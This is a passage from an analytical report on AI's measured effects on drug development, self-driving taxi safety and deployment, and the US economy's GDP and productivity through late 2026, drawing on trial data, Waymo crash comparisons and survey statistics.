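Suppose the correlation between molecules' scores and their quality is 0.5, and quality follows a bell curve. The best scorer among 1,000 molecules will on average be 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical molecule. Testing 10,000 raises this to 1.9, and testing 100,000 raises it to 2.2. With a correlation of 0.6, testing 1,000 is enough to reach 1.9. Computing power makes it easy to screen more molecules, but each additional molecule improves the expected result by less. Improving the correlation requires a better understanding of the disease, which often has to come from patients.

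Research has become harder in other fields too. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving on schedule because the industry kept hiring more researchers. For drugs, they found that research productivity fell roughly fivefold between 1970 and 2015. This decline is much smaller than Eroom's law implies, partly because they adjusted spending for researchers' pay, which rose faster than prices.

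Since about 2010 the decline has slowed or stopped, depending on the measure. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), which Scannell co-wrote, found that approvals per dollar had begun to rise. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. But Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reports that large companies' cost per drug rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. American consumer prices rose by nearly half in that time, so the real increase was about 50%. At that pace real costs double every 25 years, so productivity is still falling, but much more slowly than before.

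The number of drugs in development worldwide rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026), so a shortage of candidates does not explain the high costs.

### What protein structures changed

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 removed most of the effort from a difficult part of laboratory work, finding the shapes of proteins. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. Scientists had determined about 200,000 structures that way when DeepMind released predictions for over 200 million proteins in 2022. AlphaFold 2's accuracy came from new methods as well as more compute.

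In 2025, the Innovation Growth Lab, a research organisation, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures than they otherwise would have, so the predictions seem to help with experiments more than replace them. Papers that built on AlphaFold were also twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, and patents cited them more often. It is hard to rule out that laboratories that adopt a new tool early are unusually productive anyway. A patent citation can also come many years before a usable drug, and may never lead to one.

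A protein's structure shows where a molecule could attach, but not whether blocking the protein would help a patient or whether the molecule would damage the liver. Isomorphic Labs, the sister company DeepMind founded to develop medicines using AlphaFold, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. By the end of July it had not given a drug to a patient, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), and the company's target for starting trials had slipped from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

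### Rentosertib, from computer to Phase 3

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has the fullest public record of any AI-discovered drug. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. At the end of 2019, Insilico's software identified the protein TNIK as a target. A second system then generated molecules to fit the part of the protein where a drug could bind. The company had a candidate ready for safety testing about 18 months after it identified the target, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Santoro says the same work traditionally took four to six years.

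After Phase 1 tests in healthy volunteers, doctors tested rentosertib in patients in a Phase 2a trial at 21 Chinese sites. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The trial randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, alongside their usual treatment. It mainly tested safety, but the doctors also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

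With about 18 people in each group, these averages are very uncertain. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives 95% confidence intervals of 11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and −116 to 76 for the placebo. If the groups are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference between them is −11 to 248 millilitres, so the result is promising, but chance could still explain it. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment, and the data on quality of life were largely inconclusive.

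Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026 and called the trial the first of its kind for a drug from generative AI. (Another company's AI-engineered antibody for asthma had started Phase 3 in December 2025.) Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the planned timeline, which runs for four years if everything goes well:

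| Step | Planned completion | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 |
| Treat the last of them for 52 weeks | November 2029 | 12 |
| Obtain the first results | December 2029 | 1 |
| Apply for approval | March 2030 | 3 |
| Receive approval | September 2030 | 6 |

Approval would come almost 11 years after Insilico found the target. AI shortened the first stage, which traditionally takes four to six years, by two and a half to four and a half years. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that once a company has a drug candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

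### How AI-discovered drugs do in trials

The best-known figures come from an analysis by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules (88%) had succeeded in Phase 1, according to *Redefining drug discovery*, compared with 40 to 65% of drugs in the past. In Phase 2, only about 40% succeeded. Santoro considers that rate ordinary, while BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites a current industry average of 29%. The Phase 2 figure is based on only about ten trials. Four successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74%, so there are too few trials to tell whether AI has doubled the Phase 2 success rate or lowered it.

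More recent data from small companies show a similar but weaker pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled programmes had a 75% success rate in Phase 1 over the latest three years, well above the rate at comparable companies. In Phase 2, the programmes succeeded about as often as those at other companies. Too few had completed Phase 3 to calculate a rate, and success rates across the industry had not changed.

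Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests the idea that acting on its target will help patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at designing molecules with suitable drug properties but has not yet reduced the risk that the biological idea is wrong. The Phase 1 advantage may also partly reflect the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the criticism that most AI programmes pursue established biology, where safety problems are less likely. If so, merely average Phase 2 results are more disappointing, because well-understood targets should make success easier there too.

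Some AI-discovered drugs have also failed quickly. The first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, took less than 12 months of exploratory research instead of the usual four and a half years. Its developers abandoned it two years after the trials began. Another drug, from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS, never got past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Most drugs fail, so individual failures are weak evidence about AI in general, but no AI-discovered drug had won full FDA approval by July 2026.

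These trials mostly test drugs developed with the AI of several years ago. Developers designed rentosertib before ChatGPT existed, and a molecule designed with the models of late 2026 may not complete Phase 2 until the 2030s. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about current models, though they are the best evidence on drugs tested in people.

### Saving time and avoiding failure

Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, including three for discovery. An AI system that made discovery instantaneous would cut the total by a quarter, to nine years. Each drug would reach patients three years earlier, but after the transition, the number of new drugs each year would be the same as before unless companies also tested more candidates.

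Better candidates would have a different effect. If the share that succeed in trials doubled from one in ten to one in five, a company would have to test five candidates per approved drug instead of ten. That would halve the number of trials if each candidate went through the same ones. In practice the saving depends on which phase improves, as the figures from Sertkaya and colleagues show:

| Change | Candidates entering Phase 1 per approved drug | Candidates entering Phase 3 | Saving per approved drug |
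|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 1.7 | |
| Phase 1 success rises from 60 to 75% | 6.4 | 1.7 | $39m |
| Phase 2 success doubles from 36 to 72% | 4.0 | 1.7 | $148m |

Each approved drug costs $516 million to develop, including failures but not the cost of capital. Raising the Phase 1 success rate to the level that AI-enabled programmes have reached would save about 7% of that. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would save almost 30%, because companies would develop and test fewer drugs that don't work. Neither change would reduce the number of Phase 3 trials per approved drug, and those trials are the most expensive. Deloitte therefore regards Phase 3 failures as the critical test for AI over the next five years.

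### Decades of progress in five to ten years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He counts the five to ten years from when AI systems surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run as millions of copies.

Amodei imagines these systems doing the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments and directing people and robots to carry them out. He argues that most progress comes from a small number of broad discoveries, and that scientists could have made many of them earlier. Researchers first noticed CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes. He thinks more talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. He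 accepts that cells and animals take time to grow and that trials take time to run, so he doesn't predict a thousand years of progress.

His answer to the problem of slow trials is that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics support him up to a point. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to one over the square of the drug's effect:

n ∝ 1/d²

where d is the effect divided by the normal variation between patients. Detecting an effect of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 350 patients, while an effect of 0.6 takes only 88. If rentosertib's effect were twice as large as its Phase 3 plan assumes, 80 patients would be enough to detect it. At the planned pace, enrolment would take six and a half months instead of 26, and the drug could win approval after about two and a half years instead of four. But even a miracle drug would need the remaining 22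 months, unless the company shortened the treatment period or the regulator worked faster.

Safety testing also requires a minimum trial size, which doesn't shrink as drugs improve. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, a trial needs about 3,000 people. Regulators accept smaller trials for rare and deadly diseases, but they could hardly do so for a pill that healthy people would take for decades to slow ageing.

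Amodei's main example is the mRNA vaccines against Covid, which regulators authorised within about nine months. Pfizer's trial recorded 170 infections among some 43,000 volunteers in only about four months because the virus was spreading everywhere. Trials can't move that fast when a disease develops slowly. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease, for example, can't show a benefit until enough people in the placebo group decline, however good the drug is.

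The number of drugs needed is another difficulty. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) projects that 70 to 80 new drugs a year will reach the world market over the next five years. Fifty years at that pace would bring about 3,750 drugs, or 375 a year if compressed into a decade. If development continues to take a median of ten years, most of the drugs that arrive by 2036 are already in trials or close to them. Amodei's forecast therefore requires much faster trials, or a few treatments each far more beneficial than a typical drug. He expects some of both. A burst of discoveries within five to ten years is more plausible than a burst of approved treatments, which would probably come several years later.

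### Which delays could be shortened

Enrolment offers the most room to shorten trials. It took an average of 16.3 months per trial in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Halving that time in three successive trials would save about two years, almost as much as AI saved in discovering rentosertib. Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients at about 50 sites over 26 months, or about one patient per site every four months. Doubling the number of sites could save up to 13 months but would cost more. AI can help by searching medical records for eligible patients, but those patients still have to live near a site and agree to take part, and doctors need time to look after them.

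The pauses between trials grew by three months in 2025. During these pauses, companies analyse results, raise money and decide whether to continue. AI could prepare much of the analysis, but the people who approve a Phase 3 trial costing tens of millions of dollars may still want time to think.

Paperwork is the easiest part to automate. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reports that Merck cut the time to write a first draft of a trial report from 180 hours to 80, and that Novo Nordisk cut the time for some documentation from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. These are the companies' own figures, and nobody has replicated them. Finishing a report usually takes 83 days after the trial data are final, so even instant writing and checking would save less than three months per trial.

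Trials can also end sooner if doctors measure an early sign of benefit instead of waiting for the outcome that patients care about. Rentosertib's trials measure breathing capacity because comparing deaths would take longer and require more patients. But an early sign may mislead. In 1989 the CAST trial found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack also increased deaths. AI could find more reliable signs by comparing blood samples with patients' later health, and Insilico will collect data on blood proteins during Phase 3. However, proving that a new sign is reliable first requires following patients until the real outcome is known.

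Regulators and companies can remove some of the remaining delays without new technology. Deloitte attributes the speed of Covid research to flexible regulation, trial plans agreed in advance and unusually large investment. Average development times fell during the pandemic, but by 2025 they had returned to their 2022 peak.

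## Self-driving taxis: reliability, approval and fleets

Serious crashes are so rare that a self-driving company needs millions of miles of driving to measure how safe its cars are, whereas drug companies can test a medicine on a few hundred patients. Getting from an impressive demonstration to a public driverless taxi service took 25 years.

### From demonstrations to paying passengers

In 1995, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the 2,849 miles, while a person worked the pedals. In 2004, the US military's research agency offered a prize for any vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of desert, and the best one drove seven. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009.

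Forecasts then proved too optimistic. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be using self-driving cars within five years. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. In 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. By late July 2026, Tesla's taxis had driven 380,000 miles without a human supervisor in the car, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026).

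Waymo's driverless service has grown fast. Its driverless miles in Phoenix rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver across five areas. By September, it was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026), and it gave 1.5 million rides that month in California alone. In October, it had about 4,000 cars.

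Tesla, Waymo's main American rival, serves eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. In October, Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week nationally as Tesla, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December but did not say whether they include supervised driving, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go gave 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, and its smaller rival Pony.ai ended that year with more than 1,000 cars.

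### Why 99.9% is not enough

Suppose a car meets one tricky situation per mile and handles 99.9% of them. It fails once every 1,000 miles, and an attentive driver can correct the mistake. At the same rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would fail 4,000 times, with nobody at the wheel to correct it.

American vehicles are in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. If a self-driving car met one tricky situation per mile and every failure caused such a crash, it would have to handle 99.9997% of those situations to match human drivers. A system that handled 99.9% would look nearly perfect in a demonstration but would fail 300 times as often.

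More compute reduces failures, at least in simulation. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models at Waymo on about 450,000 hours of human driving. Each model saw five seconds of traffic and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds, much as a language model predicts the next token. The researchers then had a series of these models drive through 30-second simulated scenes. They counted a failure if the car caused a collision or ended up far ahead of or far behind the human driver's position on the route. Failures fell as a power law with training compute.

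Under a power law, each further improvement in reliability requires a large increase in compute. If the exponent were 0.15, the estimate for language models' reducible error, cutting failures to a tenth would take nearly 5 million times the compute. The exponent for driving could be higher, which would lower that figure. The fitted curve also flattens towards a floor, which Baniodeh and colleagues think may reflect limited data or the simplified scene descriptions given to the models. Their experiments covered little more than two orders of magnitude in compute and left out recognising objects from sensor data, so they can't show how much compute contributed to the safety of Waymo's actual cars.

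Driving models need more data as training compute grows. With ten times the compute, the best model is about four times as large and is trained on nearly three times as many examples. For the same training compute, the best driving model is about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model. A small model suits a car's onboard computer, but it leaves more of the training compute for examples, which someone has to collect by driving.

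### How many miles would prove it

Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car were exactly as dangerous, the chance of its driving n miles without a death would be

P = e^(−rn)

where r is the death rate per mile. This chance falls to 5% when n = ln(20)/r, or about 275 million miles. A company that drove that far without a death could therefore say with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years.

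Waymo has driven almost that far but can't pass the test, because its cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit him. Neither death appears to have been the software's fault, but the human death rate also counts crashes in which the driver was blameless. With two deaths, the requirement rises to 578 million miles. The national rate also doesn't fit city streets well, and Waymo drove many of its miles with software it has since replaced. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers.

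Less severe crashes are more common, so their rates can be measured sooner. The injury and airbag rates below come from Waymo and count vehicles in crashes on surface streets where it operates. The death rate is national.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed for 95% confidence | Waymo's rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 0.67 |
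| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 0.29 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 0.01 |
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million | |

A system that has few minor crashes could still make rare, fatal mistakes. The row for serious injuries is therefore better evidence about deaths, and it shows that Waymo had about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate.

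Simulation lets developers test self-driving software in dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method is better for testing how software handles human mistakes than for finding mistakes only software would make. In 2023, a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. Developers would have been unlikely to think of testing for this from records of human crashes.

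### What the safety comparisons found

Waymo's researchers and the insurer Swiss Re have published several comparisons with human drivers, and Teoh and colleagues supplied an independent one.

| Evidence | Driverless miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 3.8 million | 76% for property damage; no injury claims |
| Police records, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55% for all police-reported crashes, 80% for injuries |
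| Insurance claims, follow-up | 25.3 million | 88% for property damage, 92% for injuries |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | 50 million | 68% for all police-reportable crashes, 81% for injuries |
| Waymo's latest figures, 2026 | 271 million | 82% for injuries, 95% for serious injuries |

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) sorted Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). In the latest figures, Waymo had 15 injury crashes of that type, while human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. Waymo also had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists.

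Rear-end collisions fell by only 48% and make up about half of the injury crashes that remain. Waymo's cars probably don't cause most of them, and a better model can do little to stop other drivers from hitting the cars from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars only 40% less often than into human-driven ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

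Waymo's injury reduction has hardly changed as its total mileage has grown from 7 million to 271 million. The company moved into new cities and harder streets during that growth, so its software may have improved without raising the average. Still, most of the growth in the number of injuries prevented has come from driving more miles.

### How fair the comparisons are

Teoh and colleagues and Waymo agree almost exactly on injuries, but their underlying rates differ by a factor of about 2.5.

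| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 1.49 | 0.28 |
| Waymo | 3.77 | 0.67 |

Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars mostly drive. Teoh and colleagues used police records for whole urban areas. To make the counts comparable, they read 736 crash reports and kept only those crashes that they judged, subjectively, a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction would be 74%. The least favourable combination, which compares Waymo's own crash count with the lower human rate, still gives a 55% reduction. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because the count includes injuries too slight for most people to report.

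Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. About half of the Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes were empty, and 81% of crashes involving empty cars damaged only property, compared with 55% of those involving occupied cars. This can't explain the whole gap, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell just as much as injury crashes.

Road type may also matter. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes. Both main comparisons exclude freeways, and the figures cover little or no driving in snow.

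Streetsblog (2026) argues that the average human driver is too low a standard. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a careful driver who switches to a robotaxi gains less than the headline figure. The insurance study uses a somewhat stricter test by comparing Waymo only with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety features. Waymo's injury claims were still 90% lower than theirs.

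None of this applies to other companies. Tesla and the rest publish too little about their mileage for outsiders to calculate comparable crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types across all American operators, which doesn't show how often crashes happen.

### What slows expansion

**Permits** differ by state. Tesla has expanded fastest in Texas and Florida, which have fewer rules, while its cars in California still need human drivers. In August 2026, California let Waymo expand from five counties to 18. Waymo said the rollout would be gradual, so approval was not its only constraint. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas, three of them in California (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

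**Local knowledge** takes time to acquire. Waymo's cars drive only on roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and a good record in one city is incomplete evidence about the next. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% above that of human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes. Waymo needed 21 million miles there to show a clear reduction, which was 84% for injuries. Its cars will also have to handle snow in Denver, where service opened in September.

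A busy self-driving taxi spreads its purchase price over many rides. Waymo had more than 2,100 cars in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas, according to Bloomberg estimates republished in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). That works out at about 24 rides a day for each car. If a car cost $100,000 and lasted five years, its price would come to about $2.30 a ride. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and has raised $5 billion in debt (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

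A larger fleet doesn't necessarily carry more people. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. The cars had no rider for 47.9% of those miles, so each mile with a passenger took 1.9 miles of driving. If a Waymo trip replaces a private car trip with no empty miles, the 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile becomes a reduction of about 65% per trip.

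**Remote staff** help when a car is unsure what to do. In California they helped 161,824 times that quarter, or about once every 200 miles, which was no better than the quarter before. If Waymo had five times as many cars and each drove as far as today's do, its staff would need to answer a request about every six seconds. The need for remote help is one limit that better models could ease directly.

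**Incidents** can stop a whole fleet, because every car runs similar software. Uber's programme shut down after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. In 2026, Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, and its weekly rides in California fell. Federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

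**Public opposition** doesn't depend on average crash rates. After Waymo cars killed animals, residents protested and San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder asked California to let communities vote on whether to allow driverless cars, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

### How much of the safety gain has arrived

Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. In early 2026, Waymo was driving just over 4 million miles a week, or roughly 200 million a year, which is one mile for every 16,000 that Americans drive. Adding Tesla's miles would not change that share much.

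At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 3.2 trillion miles of driving a year leads to about 35,000 deaths. If driverless cars prevented 80% of them, which nobody has yet shown, replacing every human driver would save about 28,000 lives a year. On the same assumption, Waymo saves fewer than two lives a year at its present mileage. The evidence for its effect on serious injuries is stronger, and the company estimates that it prevents one serious-injury crash about every eight days.

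Halving Waymo's injury rate would prevent only 11% more injury crashes per mile, because its cars already avoid 82% of them. Doubling the fleet would double the total number prevented, if the new cars drove as much and as safely as the existing ones. At about 50,000 miles per car a year, doing a tenth of American driving would require 6.4 million cars. Waymo would reach that number in nearly 11 years if it doubled its fleet every year.

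## The American economy up to late 2026

Self-driving taxis do too little of America's driving to affect national statistics, but spending on AI already affects them. AI can raise gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, in two ways. Building data centres adds to GDP within months, even if nobody ever uses the computers, but the effect ends when construction does. Using AI could have a lasting effect, but only if it helps people produce more per hour, which usually requires them to change how they work.

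### What the building boom adds

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's first estimate. A month later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 4.3%. Business investment grew several times as fast. Most of the first estimates below come from Wiseman (2026), *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, and the revised components come from a Chinese news report, 牛 (2026), *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3%*.

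| Growth at an annual rate, third quarter of 2026 | First estimate | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Consumer spending | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Business investment | 12.7% | 16.1% |
| All equipment | 20.9% | 21.8% |
| Computers and other information equipment | 37.4% | |
| Software | 9.6% | |
| Research and development | 7.5% | |

Much of this equipment comes from abroad, and GDP covers only domestic production. Statisticians calculate it as

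GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company pays $80 million for imported servers and $20 million to American builders. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $80 million, so GDP rises by $20 million.

In the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to GDP growth as imports of computers, parts and semiconductors subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). The comparison leaves out data-centre buildings and power stations, which American workers build, so the overall net effect was probably positive.

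Importing AI equipment does not in itself lower US GDP, because the imports subtracted in the GDP formula are already counted in investment. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, misreads this subtraction when it concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back. It cites an estimate that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth, but if companies had not bought the servers, neither the imports nor the matching investment would have been recorded. The quarter may also be unusual, because companies were buying ahead of a tariff due in December.

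In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) make a broader calculation that includes data centres and power facilities. They find that the buildout contributed meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to early 2026, though its contribution varied greatly from quarter to quarter with imports.

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If data-centre spending rises from $400 billion one year to $600 billion the next and then stays there, it adds to growth in the year of the rise but not afterwards, even though the country is still building at a record pace. A fall back to $400 billion would subtract as much from growth as the rise had added.

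Some data-centre construction has also replaced other investment. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that investment in other structures has been falling since the start of 2025, and that businesses in parts of the country can't find construction workers. Computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1%. But Baker thinks the AI boom has lifted consumer spending, because richer households are spending their stock market gains. Counts of servers don't measure this effect, and a fall in share prices could reverse it.

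### Three surveys, three adoption rates

For AI to raise productivity, firms have to use what the data centres produce. Estimates of how many do so range from under a fifth to over three-quarters. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three surveys from the end of 2025:

| Who answered | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, to the Census Bureau | Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
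| Individuals | Share of people who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Senior executives | Share of the labour force at firms that use any AI | 78% |
| Senior executives | Share of the labour force at firms that use language models | 54% |

All three surveys could be right, since one counts firms and the others count people. Imagine 100 firms, of which eight have 200 employees each and the rest have five each. If the eight large firms and ten of the small ones use AI, 18% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 80% of all workers. If half of their employees use AI themselves, 40% of all workers use it. These invented numbers are close to the survey results, so the difference in what is counted could explain most of the disagreement. Allen also considers it the most likely main cause.

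Survey wording also affects how many firms report using AI. The Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks, and until late 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, so a firm that used a chatbot only for marketing could truthfully answer no. Executives may not know that their staff use chatbots, or may overstate the firm's use because AI sounds modern.

A fourth result matches the highest rate but is probably not independent of it. Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69% of the businesses used AI, and 78% of those in the United States did. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta ran the American part and also runs the executive survey that Allen used, so both 78% figures probably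 come from the same answers.

### Wide use, few hours

Adoption rates count a firm that asks a chatbot for one slogan the same as a firm that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI agents, and most adopters are closer to the first. *Firm Data on AI*, the working paper behind the four-country survey, found that executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week and that a quarter never used it. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American executives, also describes adoption as widespread but shallow.

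Training and encouragement help less than one might expect. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, aleximas's running review of the research, includes an update of the Danish study of chatbots. In the update, 93% of workers at workplaces that provided both a chatbot and training had used AI for work, but only 28% used it every day.

Of the executives in the four-country survey, 89% saw no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw none on employment. The average productivity gain was 0.29% over the three years, or about 0.1% a year. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years and a 0.7% fall in employment, mostly through reduced hiring.

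American finance chiefs were more positive. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, their answers implied revenue-based gains in 2025 alone of about 0.8% in finance and highly skilled services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. The executives believed their gains were considerably larger. They may have overestimated, like the programmers who felt faster than they were. But the work may also have improved before sales show it, and most of the gains came from new products and reaching customers, which take time to pay off.

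### Output per hour and what lies behind it

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026). One quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Productivity rose 2.4% over the year ending that quarter, so its annual growth rate in the other three quarters was only about 1.6%.

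| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Recent growth is fast compared with the 2010s but ordinary compared with the past eighty years. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the latest year.

The third-quarter figure was initially 3.6%. Almost all of the revision came from higher output, and IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that new data on software prices accounted for much of the increase in investment. When companies spend 10% more on software, they have bought 10% more if prices are unchanged, but no more than before if prices have risen by 10%. Some of the jump in productivity therefore depends on how statisticians compare this year's software with last year's, which is difficult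 when the product keeps changing.

Output per hour also rises when workers have more equipment. Economists call this capital deepening, and TFP leaves it out. To get this gain, someone has to pay for the equipment and keep replacing it.

This seems to describe much of the recent growth. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, 2026) finds that since 2022 labour productivity has grown solidly but total factor productivity (TFP) only modestly. It uses a statistical model in which the economy alternates between long periods of fast and slow productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability of being in a fast period was 57% based on labour productivity but only 21% based on TFP.

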